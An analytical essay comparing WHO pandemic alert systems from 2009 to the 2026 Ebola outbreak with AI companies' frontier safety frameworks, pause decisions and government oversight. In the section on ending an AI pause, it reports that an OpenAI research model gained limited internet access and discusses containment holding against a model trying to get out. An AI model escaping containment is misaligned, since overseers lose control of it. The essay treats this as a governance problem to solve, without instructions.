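The six phases led to three responses: prepare, contain, and carry out the plan. Containment was impossible in 2009, so only two were left. The move from Phase 5 to Phase 6, which ministers and officials agonised over for six weeks, did not change what countries were supposed to do. Those with the virus were already supposed to be carrying out their plans, and the others were supposed to be preparing. Phase 6 mattered in practice because governments and companies had attached their own consequences to it.

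The extra stages had some use. A ministry might well rehearse with more urgency in Phase 2, when an animal virus has started to infect people, than in Phase 1. The committee accepted that phases helped with planning and objected mainly to using them to manage a response. It suggested that three might be enough: baseline, alert and pandemic. Its criticism is strongest for Phase 6, because when a stage has no action of its own, other people's contracts can determine what it sets off.

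### The 2013 revision

In June 2013 the WHO replaced the scale with four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. The Director-General would declare a pandemic after hearing from experts, based on a risk assessment instead of a count of countries. Medical Xpress' *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism* (2013) quotes the new description of the pandemic phase, a "period of global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype". In 2009 the WHO had dropped the requirement for a new subtype. With the requirement restored, a literal reader could again exclude the 2009 virus.

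More importantly, the global phase no longer called for national action. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* explains that the phases describe how a pandemic may emerge and spread, and that countries should base their response on their own assessment of its severity. They can scale measures up or down and introduce them at different times in different places.

Such a system would have suited 2009 better. A government with mild cases and quiet hospitals could have accepted that there was a pandemic without feeling it had to start a mass campaign. Chan might also have declared the pandemic sooner, because ministers would have had less reason to fear the announcement.

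But governments also lost a reason to act. Under the old scale, a health minister could cite the WHO's phase number to the finance ministry, and a journalist could ask why the national plan was not yet in force. Today a government that does nothing can say its own assessment did not justify doing more, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that was judgment or neglect. The new approach also assumes that countries can assess the risk themselves. When the WHO asked states about their progress under the IHR, 128 of 194 replied, and as few as 10% of those had fully established the required capacities. That was before the revision, but it suggests that many governments would have struggled without an external signal.

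Some countries wanted more structure. The CDC replaced the US federal government's stages with six intervals, two before a pandemic and four during it, to guide planning and decisions. A national agency can at least match such stages to reports from the country's hospitals and laboratories.

Vaccine contracts could still depend on the WHO's pandemic alerts. In its FAQ on the new guidance, the WHO (2013) acknowledged that declaring a pandemic might trigger regulatory actions or bring "legal or contractual agreements" into effect. Although the WHO could tell health ministries that the global phase required nothing of them, it could not stop them from tying contracts to it.

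### How the influenza and polio alerts ended

The 2009 guidance had a reasonably clear criterion for ending an alert, which was that influenza had returned to its usual seasonal level. In early June 2010 the Emergency Committee thought the most intense activity had probably passed in many parts of the world. This was close to the guidance's description of a post-peak period, but the committee judged it too early for complacency, and the alert remained at Phase 6. On 10 August the committee advised that influenza was returning to seasonal patterns, and Chan ended Phase 6 and the PHEIC together, 14 months after she declared the pandemic.

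A few countries still had intense epidemics that day, and the virus kept circulating for years. The alert could end anyway because health officials had decades of data on ordinary influenza and could see that the new virus had begun to behave like it.

For many governments the announcement changed little, because they had already had to decide for themselves when to end their own measures. An exit rule for the global alert was little help in deciding when to close a vaccination centre. On 12 January 2010 the French health ministry was still considering whether to keep its nearly empty centres open until March in case of a second wave. It closed them on 30 January. Britain's Health Protection Agency concluded that "triggers for starting and, as importantly, stopping actions had not been developed".

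The polio emergency has not ended. The WHO declared a PHEIC over the international spread of poliovirus on 5 May 2014 and asked its Emergency Committee to reassess it every three months. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the committee met for the 45th time in May 2026 and that the Director-General then extended the temporary recommendations again.

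The polio emergency has lasted 12 years even though these reviews have taken place about every three months. The definition of a PHEIC contains no numerical condition for ending one. Because the aim for polio is eradication, any remaining international spread is also a reason to continue, and stopping could look like giving up. The emergency may still be useful, since it allows the WHO to issue recommendations to affected countries, but it is difficult to call the event "extraordinary" after so long. A review date makes somebody consider whether the alert should end, but it doesn't set a standard for the evidence needed to end it, whereas the comparison with seasonal influenza did in 2010.

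### When AI developers treated a threshold as reached

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes this as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached its weapons threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. By release, Anthropic had made the model more resistant to jailbreaks and strengthened the protection of its weights, although it had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier.

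OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first release that the company treated as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used automated monitors to check conversations and took action against accounts that broke the rules. It had warned in June that it expected its coming models to reach this level, so it had some time to prepare.

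That August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Defenders of computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so a model that refused every risky question would have been of little use to defenders. OpenAI therefore combined monitoring with a programme that gave vetted users more access.

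In all these cases, the developer had switched on the safeguards by the day of release. This was easier to achieve because the developer also chose the day, whereas the WHO could not delay a virus until a vaccine was ready. Having a safeguard in place is also little evidence of how well it works, which depends on how long it holds up against people trying to get round it.

Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research was a harder case, because a classifier that screens users' questions about weapons does little about a danger that arises from faster research inside the company. By the end of that month, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Whether or not the threshold prompted the pause, the stated reason implies that some necessary measures were not ready.

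Outsiders often cannot tell in advance what a company will do when its AI reaches a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Among other things, it checked whether each framework set a measurable threshold for the risk and another for how effective the safeguards must be once the risk reaches that level. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

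Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. For the risk of losing control of a model, most described research they hoped to do. The scores are based on what the companies wrote, so a company with a low score may be better prepared than its document suggests. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but when a framework is this vague, it is unclear what would count as a violation.

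The vaccine contracts had the opposite problem, because they committed governments to quantities and prices before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be. An AI framework could avoid both problems by specifying the safeguard and the standard it must meet, while letting the developer adjust how widely to apply it as evidence comes in.

### Writing safeguards into state emergency plans

Zhang and colleagues propose making such frameworks part of China's emergency management system. Chinese law divides emergency work into four successive phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and recovering and rebuilding. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention.

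Before a company can offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it has to keep certain documents and pass an assessment covering 31 security risks. The proposal would also require the company to maintain a framework that names several capability thresholds beyond its current model's abilities and the safeguards it would put in place at each. The company would have to test the model for catastrophic risks as well. The safeguards would then take effect "automatically", which, according to the proposal, would avoid the chaos of devising a response during a crisis.

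A law of this kind could fill a gap left by voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks, but by December 2025 eight of them had not, including all three Chinese signatories. The Chinese phases also avoid the WHO's mismatch between stages and responses, because each phase is defined by the work to be done in it.

Britain's experience with its vaccine contracts gives some reason to be wary of safeguards that take effect automatically. If a test turned out to be a poor measure of danger, the state would need a way to scale the safeguards back. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that frameworks work best for foreseeable, measurable dangers, and that government rules can become rigid. Chinese regulators have also acted quickly without a threshold. In early 2026 they restricted OpenClaw, an AI agent anyone can download, at state-owned companies and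 government agencies over data security concerns.

The proposal is less useful on the last two phases. During an emergency, a company would suspend or restrict access to a critically dangerous model. Afterwards it would investigate what went wrong without assigning blame, update its policies and hold regular exercises. None of the suggested measures specifies when people could start using the model again.

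### Ending an AI pause

OpenAI faced a similar question in 2026. On 20 September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and the pause lasted until 1 October. The company had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. The September pause followed a containment failure rather than a capability test, but OpenAI still had to decide when it was safe to resume.

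OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current controls. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release.

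The case for resuming rested on better containment, since the pause had not made the models less capable. An if-then commitment likewise implies that work stops until the safeguards are ready. This suits AI better than waiting for the danger to subside, because a model does not lose its abilities with time, whereas people acquire immunity to a new influenza virus and it settles into a seasonal pattern.

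The difficulty is that the developer both builds the safeguards and decides when they are good enough. An outside inspector could test the 35-second limit with a stopwatch, but would find it much harder to establish that the containment will hold against a more capable model that is trying to get out. OpenAI's November account also came too late to help outsiders judge the decision to resume. If a developer published its conditions for restarting on the day it stopped, outsiders could check whether it had met them when it restarted.

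Safeguards on a released model need a different kind of exit. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it called the step provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the threshold. Its 2026 policy has no such condition, so the protections could continue indefinitely, like the polio emergency. That may be tolerable for classifiers, whose main drawbacks are the computing power they use and some wrongly refused requests, but an indefinite halt to training would be much harder to justify.

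## Fixed rules or judgment: who decides that the line is crossed

Coverage in the BMJ, a British medical journal, had suggested that drug company profits influenced the declaration of a pandemic. Margaret Chan replied in June 2010, in *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ*, that the WHO had raised the alert according to "clearly defined virological and epidemiological criteria" and that "It is hard to bend these criteria, no matter what the motive."

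This was only partly true. The rule made it hard to declare Phase 6 too early, because it required outbreaks in a second region, which nobody at the WHO could have invented. It did much less to prevent a late declaration, as the WHO showed when it waited weeks after Japan's outbreak.

The PHEIC leaves far more to judgment than the phases do, because none of its three criteria (an extraordinary event, a risk to other states through international spread, and a possible need for a coordinated response) is numerical. On 25 April 2009 the Emergency Committee applied both systems to the same evidence and advised Chan to declare a PHEIC but stay at Phase 3. She declared the PHEIC that day, but the phase system, which depended on counting outbreaks, took another 47 days to reach its top level.

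Even the phases left some room for discretion. On 29 April, before the move to Phase 5, Chan consulted the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur. According to the WHO's Review Committee, the three officers agreed that the virus had reached Phase 5 because it was now passing between people in two countries of one region. The published criterion was stricter, since it required sustained community outbreaks in both countries. The virus had very probably met that condition too, but this was a matter of judgment. Chan and the three officers made that judgment without the other committee members, whom they agreed to inform before the public announcement.

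This shortcut did little harm, because the question was nearly factual and the answer was fairly clear. It would matter more in deciding whether to declare a PHEIC, because the definition leaves so much to judgment that a large part of the committee's value lies in its members' differing views.

### How the WHO has used its discretion

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat et al., 2025) examines 101 public statements that Emergency Committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023. The statements cover ten events, seven of which the WHO declared emergencies. The study confirms earlier findings that the committees applied the three criteria inconsistently, as some of the best-known cases show.

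| Event | Decision | Reasons in the committee's statements |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | PHEIC after the first meeting | Serious event, although much information was missing |
| Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), 2013–15 | No PHEIC | No established spread between people; outbreaks mostly in healthcare settings |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | PHEIC in August | International spread |
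| Zika, 2016 | PHEIC | Clusters in different regions and "considerable gaps in knowledge" |
| Ebola in eastern Congo, 2018–20 | No PHEIC after three meetings, PHEIC after the fourth | A case in the city of Goma; too little attention from the world |
| COVID-19, 2020 | No PHEIC after the first meeting, PHEIC a week later | Many more cases in other countries |
| Mpox, 2022 | No PHEIC after the first meeting, PHEIC after the second | Spread to countries with no earlier outbreaks, but few severe cases |

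Some of the variation is reasonable, because Zika and influenza are different diseases. But the same fact could support declaring an emergency in one case and not in another. Gaps in knowledge helped justify the Zika declaration, while in other cases a committee wanted to know more before recommending one. The lack of established spread between people was a reason not to declare MERS an emergency, yet the COVID-19 committee found such spread at its first meeting and still did not recommend a declaration.

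The WHO declared a PHEIC over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak and after nearly 1,000 people had died. In March 2015 the Associated Press reported, based on internal emails and documents, that senior WHO officials had already discussed an emergency declaration in June 2014. They worried that it could anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. These concerns were legitimate, and a country that expects a declaration to hurt it may become less willing to report cases. But they had no bearing on whether the event was extraordinary or likely to spread. Because the definition of a PHEIC was so loose, officials could give weight to these concerns without saying so publicly.

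The committee was more open about its reasons when it considered eastern Congo. It advised against a PHEIC three times before July 2019. By the third meeting it had accepted that cases in Uganda "constitute international spread of disease" and that the outbreak was extraordinary, but it did not think formal recommendations would improve the response. A month later a case appeared in Goma, a city of two million people with links to the rest of the region, and the committee changed its advice. It also hoped that a declaration would make the world "take notice and redouble our efforts".

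The committee was treating the PHEIC as a tool, so it considered what a declaration would achieve as well as the event itself. This is a sensible way to treat an alarm, but the definition is about the event, so an outsider who read only the definition could not have predicted the decision.

COVID-19 did the most damage to the WHO's reputation for judgment. The committee met on 22 January 2020, but the WHO did not declare a PHEIC until 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic response concluded that this delay lost a critical week, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. The panel's interim report had measured from the first alarm in Wuhan and found a delay of a whole month, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. On that measure, the committee's hesitation accounts for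 about a quarter of the delay. Many governments also did little in the weeks after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much. The committee itself complained in January of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice, since it could only recommend a full emergency or nothing.

With mpox, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, used his final authority under the IHR when the committee was divided. At its first meeting in 2022, the committee advised against a PHEIC, noting that few patients were severely ill but that the virus was spreading in countries that had never had outbreaks. Tedros still declared one after the second meeting. Hemmat et al. describe this as the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on a declaration. It was also the first time a committee had discussed all three criteria explicitly and in detail, so readers could see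 where members disagreed. The WHO ended that emergency in May 2023 and declared another over mpox in 2024.

The committees now explain themselves much more fully. Their statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 words from then on. The first, in 2009, was 217 words long. The brevity of the early statements slightly complicates the charge of inconsistency, because the committees may have had good reasons that they didn't publish. Hemmat et al. acknowledge that they could not see the private deliberations. But governments cannot use unpublished reasons to predict when the next alarm will come.

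### The pandemic emergency and the Ebola outbreak of 2026

In 2020, member states discussed adding an alert level below the PHEIC. Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies* reports that Lothar Wieler, who chaired a review of the IHR, told the World Health Assembly that this option needed clear examination. An intermediate level would have given the COVID-19 committee something short of a PHEIC to recommend on 22 January. States eventually added a level above the PHEIC instead.

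A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

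All four conditions have to apply. This makes the new level harder to reach than Phase 6 was in 2009, because wide spread is not enough. An outbreak of mostly mild influenza that hospitals could cope with would probably not qualify. But a high risk is enough to satisfy the first three conditions, so the Director-General can act on a forecast. None of the conditions has a numerical threshold. Hemmat et al. point out that the condition on geographical spread overlaps with the PHEIC criterion on international spread, and fear that the old inconsistencies will get worse unless the WHO explains how it will interpret both.

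The new level got its first test in a fresh outbreak on 17 May 2026, when Tedros determined that an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus that had no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Congo, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two more people had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, with no apparent link to each other.

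Tedros judged that the outbreak was probably much larger than these figures suggested. Eight of the first 13 samples from different areas had tested positive, clusters of unexplained deaths were appearing across Ituri province, and at least four health workers had died. The missing information was a reason to act. A rule requiring, say, 100 confirmed cases would have made the WHO wait, because Congo had tested so few people.

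Tedros made the determination before the Emergency Committee had met, which he told reporters on 20 May no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). He had consulted the health ministers of both countries and thought action was urgent. He relied on the second paragraph of Article 12, which covers cases where the Director-General and the affected state agree that there is an emergency, and which calls for the committee's views on temporary recommendations. His decision appears to conflict with the Review Committee's 2011 account of the IHR, in which a Director-General could declare a PHEIC only after seeking the Emergency Committee's advice. But earlier Directors-General had also asked for advice on the declaration itself, and this practice had come to look like a requirement.

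The committee met on 19 May, two days after the determination, and agreed with Tedros on both points. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) lists the temporary recommendations that followed on 22 May, which covered treatment centres, contact tracing and safe burials, and advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. The change of order therefore made little practical difference this time. Disagreement would have been more awkward, because the committee's members would have had to contradict a public declaration.

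The committee met again on 18 August. It called the outbreak's growth and spread in Congo "of grave concern", although Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Tedros again determined that the event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. By 26 August, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths in Congo. By 17 November, according to a later WHO update, Congo's confirmed cases had about doubled to 11,613, and almost half of those patients had died. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases but had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

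The PHEIC remains in force after a third committee meeting in November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths in Congo by 24 November, and described the security situation as a significant obstacle. The 17 May judgment about the outbreak's size has proved right, but declaring an emergency early was not enough to contain it.

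The decision not to declare a pandemic emergency is harder to assess, because Tedros's May determination explained how the event met each of the PHEIC's criteria but not which of the conditions for a pandemic emergency it failed. A plausible reason is that the virus has reached several countries but has spread widely in only one. Explaining why an event does not qualify as a pandemic emergency would help governments understand the new level as much as explaining why one does.

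### Who decides in an AI company

Under the main AI frameworks, the company's own leaders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 leaves approval of safeguards to internal councils. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the RSP, and under version 2.2 this officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient.

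OpenAI's arrangement resembles the WHO's in that a group advises and a leader decides, but OpenAI's advisers are employees. More importantly, OpenAI's leader may have to withdraw a product after deciding that a threshold has been crossed, which Tedros did not have to do when he declared an emergency.

The early RSP's preset safeguards and promise to pause were meant to leave these leaders less to decide. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it said it had expected that the promise would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and that other companies would introduce similar policies. It had also expected to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act as well.

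Anthropic says the first two hopes were largely fulfilled. Its staff developed better classifiers because ASL-3 required them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The third hope was not fulfilled, partly because the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was either low or high. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

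Anthropic took precautions anyway, but "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument to put to governments that were more interested in competitiveness. The later safeguards were also a problem, because the research organisation RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers and judged that it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its higher ASLs loosely, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

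### Risk reports in place of preset steps

Version 3.0 therefore replaced most of the preset escalation with judgments that Anthropic must publish. Every three to six months, the company has to release a Risk Report describing what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how large the remaining risk is. The report must also explain why the company decided to keep developing and deploying its models. It includes models used only by staff if Anthropic thinks they pose significant additional risks. A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments, though it will publicly grade its progress towards them. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do.

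Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still has some fixed rules, chiefly the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. But at the threshold for AI research, version 3.0 committed the company only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. The old policy had required an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A similar requirement, for a "strong argument", now appears among the policy's recommendations to the industry.

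Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments to a wider public, led the rewrite. According to GovAI's summary of his defence, he acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause whenever this is necessary to keep risks low. But he stresses how much work it took to put the ASL-3 protections into practice, argues that no company can currently meet the strictest security standards, and does not expect sufficient regulation soon. Anthropic also expects that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it stopped alone and fell behind.

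Anthropic also argued that when crossing a threshold means very costly safeguards or a pause, a company has a strong reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it. The influenza record supports this, since ministers pressed Chan to hold off on declaring Phase 6 mainly because of what they thought the declaration would set off. After rewriting its policy, Anthropic did declare its threshold for AI research met, in November 2026, based on a forecast. It might have done the same under the old policy, but the consequences for the company would have been heavier.

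The critics' best point is that a company may achieve little by admitting a danger if it gives up little in doing so. GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Stopping work would have shown governments that a company took the danger seriously, and the reviewers doubted that a report calling the risk too high while defending deployment would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. Some people felt misled, because they had understood the old commitment as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them.

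Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used an exception to get round it, or dropped it and explained why, and the last was the most honest. Their argument is persuasive about the choice Anthropic faced in February 2026, but less so as a defence of judgment in general, because it assumes that nobody could enforce the rule. They also pointed out that a company which blames the lack of collective action ought to press harder for regulation.

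The new policy puts some checks on the company's judgment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends partly on how little risk Anthropic's models add to what already exists. An outside reviewer must examine the report if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the text. "Highly capable" roughly means that a model could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect the balance of power between states. Otherwise, Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out.

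### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The exception that Williams and Freund had in mind was in the RSP from the beginning, but the second version broadened it. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put serious effort into asking the US government to regulate the risk.

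Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it promises a lower level and will go further if others do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor whose safeguards are demonstrably more effective, if the costs are comparable.

Other companies have similar clauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

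These clauses rest on a sound argument. Suppose one company sells, without safeguards, a model that can help people build a weapon. If a second company adds safeguards to an equally capable model, a determined attacker will use the first company's model instead, so the safeguards burden the second company and prevent little harm.

But every company can reason this way. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous, unguarded models, and the same few people would misuse whichever was available. Each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, because the other four would remain if it withdrew. The total risk stays as high as before, and no company has a reason of its own to reduce it. The clause also requires a company to judge its competitors' models and safeguards, which it may know very little about, when it would gain from judging them to be poor.

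It helps that OpenAI has made public acknowledgement a condition of relaxing a safeguard, because a competitor could then dispute its justification. It would help more if the company first had to name the other developer and the safeguard that developer lacks.

### When a government decides

A government can solve the competitor problem by applying the same requirement to everyone. It can also stop a company that does not want to stop, as the United States did in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release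 of GPT-5.6, and it did. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days and affected models that Anthropic had already released. No company's framework would have made another party withdraw its models. But the decision was less open than a PHEIC declaration, for which the IHR at least provide a published definition, a named decider and a committee. In early November, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. A developer planning its next model would have found it hard to predict what might lead to another withdrawal, and outsiders could not easily judge whether officials were treating companies alike.

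Amodei proposed a legal basis for such powers in his November essay. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and the government could block training runs it considered too risky. He also suggested making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

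The proposal combines a rule with judgment. The waiting period would apply without proof that a particular model was dangerous, and it would give evaluators time to work. The power to block training would cover cases that the rule's drafters did not foresee. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model, and the law would need to specify what evidence justifies a block and how a company can challenge it. The essay partly answers Williams and Freund, who had found Anthropic's efforts on regulation weaker than the company's own argument required.

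### A fixed line that requires a published decision

The WHO's 2009 criteria showed that a fixed rule is only as good as the assumption behind it. Fixed rules suit dangers that people have seen before and can measure, but capability thresholds mostly concern dangers that are new and that people cannot measure.

Judgment works better than fixed rules when events are unexpected. In April 2009 and May 2026, the WHO's Director-General could declare an emergency within days of learning about a new outbreak, when few cases had been confirmed. But the same freedom allowed officials to delay declaring an emergency over Ebola in West Africa for reasons they kept private. The risk of such delay is greater at AI companies, because they bear much of the burden of acting and hold most of the evidence.

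Rules can fix when a decision must be made without fixing what is decided. The IHR already do this at an earlier stage. A state that detects a health event must assess whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it may spread internationally, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours, whether or not it thinks there is an emergency. Mexico used this procedure to report the La Gloria outbreak 13 days before Chan declared a PHEIC.

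The same idea could apply to raising the alarm. Suppose the 2009 guidance had required the Director-General, within a week of a second region reporting community spread, either to declare Phase 6 or to publish her reasons for not doing so. After Japan's cases jumped in mid-May, Chan could still have waited, but she would have had to argue that the Japanese outbreaks did not meet the criterion or admit that she was waiting for another reason, such as the vaccine supply. Others could then have challenged her reasons while there was still time to change the decision.

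For an AI developer, the line could be the point at which agreed tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. The company would then have, say, 14 days to publish whether it considers the threshold reached, what evidence it relied on, which safeguards it chose and what would change its mind. If it missed the deadline, the stricter safeguards would apply automatically. This would fit the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic describes, because the company would not have to claim that its tests had settled the question. Because crossing the line would only require an explanation, the line could be set low, and the company would have less reason to avoid it.

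Anthropic's Risk Reports already contain much of what such a decision would need, and differ mainly in timing. A report due every three to six months can come long after a model has become difficult to assess, especially if only staff use that model. A deadline that runs from the date of a test result would avoid this delay. The content could follow Tedros's example from May 2026, when he went through the definition of a PHEIC and gave his evidence for each part.

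A company could respond with vague text or redact the most important evidence. It could also publish a frank account of a serious danger and carry on, which is what worried Williams and Freund about Risk Reports. That risk may be acceptable if the company can add the safeguard later, because critics have time to object. But it is unacceptable for an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, so the company should publish its decision early enough for someone outside the company to stop the step.

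## Conflicts of interest and secrecy

Publishing the reasons for a decision helps only if people trust whoever gives them. The WHO explained why it declared Phase 6, but it did not name the experts who had advised it or the companies that had paid some of them. In the first week of June 2010, a medical journal and a European parliamentary committee criticised it for withholding this information.

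### What the two inquiries alleged

The BMJ worked with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London, on *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010). Cohen and Carter objected that scientists with ties to drug companies had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance since 1999, and that the WHO had not told its readers about those ties. They did not show that any company had bought a decision. One contributor to the guidance was the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza (ESWI), a group of scientists that lobbied politicians and got all its funding from Roche and other manufacturers.

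| WHO work | Who took part | Ties that Cohen and Carter documented |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic plan, 1999 | René Snacken, Daniel Lavanchy and four others, with ESWI | Snacken wrote for a Roche promotional booklet; Lavanchy, then a WHO employee, appeared at a symposium that Roche sponsored |
| Guidelines on vaccines and antivirals, 2004: section on antivirals | Fred Hayden | Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time; GSK had done so until 2002 |
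| Same guidelines: section on vaccines | Arnold Monto | Fees and research support from Roche and GSK |
| Same guidelines: section on pandemic influenza | Karl Nicholson | Fees and travel costs from Roche and GSK; he dated his last financial relations with Roche to 2001 |
| Emergency Committee, 2009–10 | Monto, John Wood and Masato Tashiro | GSK paid Monto $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009; Wood and Tashiro had no personal ties, though Wood's institute worked closely with manufacturers |

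Monto and Nicholson had declared their ties in medical journals. All three scientists who wrote the 2004 guidelines told the reporters that the WHO collected declarations of interest from people who attended its meetings. The WHO therefore probably knew about the ties, but it did not disclose them in the guidelines. When the reporters asked to see the declarations, Chan's office refused. Steven Miles, a bioethicist, pointed out in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010) that health officials in countries such as Thailand or Nepal might not have access to the journals where the scientists had disclosed their ties.

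The guidelines advised countries that wanted antivirals for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance, and many did. The evidence for the drugs was weaker than this stockpiling suggests. Pekka Kurki, who helped assess Roche's oseltamivir for the European regulator in 2002, told Cohen and Carter that its effects were "clear but not very impressive" and that the trials had not shown an effect on serious complications. A Roche-sponsored study, with Hayden as a main author, claimed that the drug cut hospital admissions by 60%, but independent reviewers at the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, later could not verify this.

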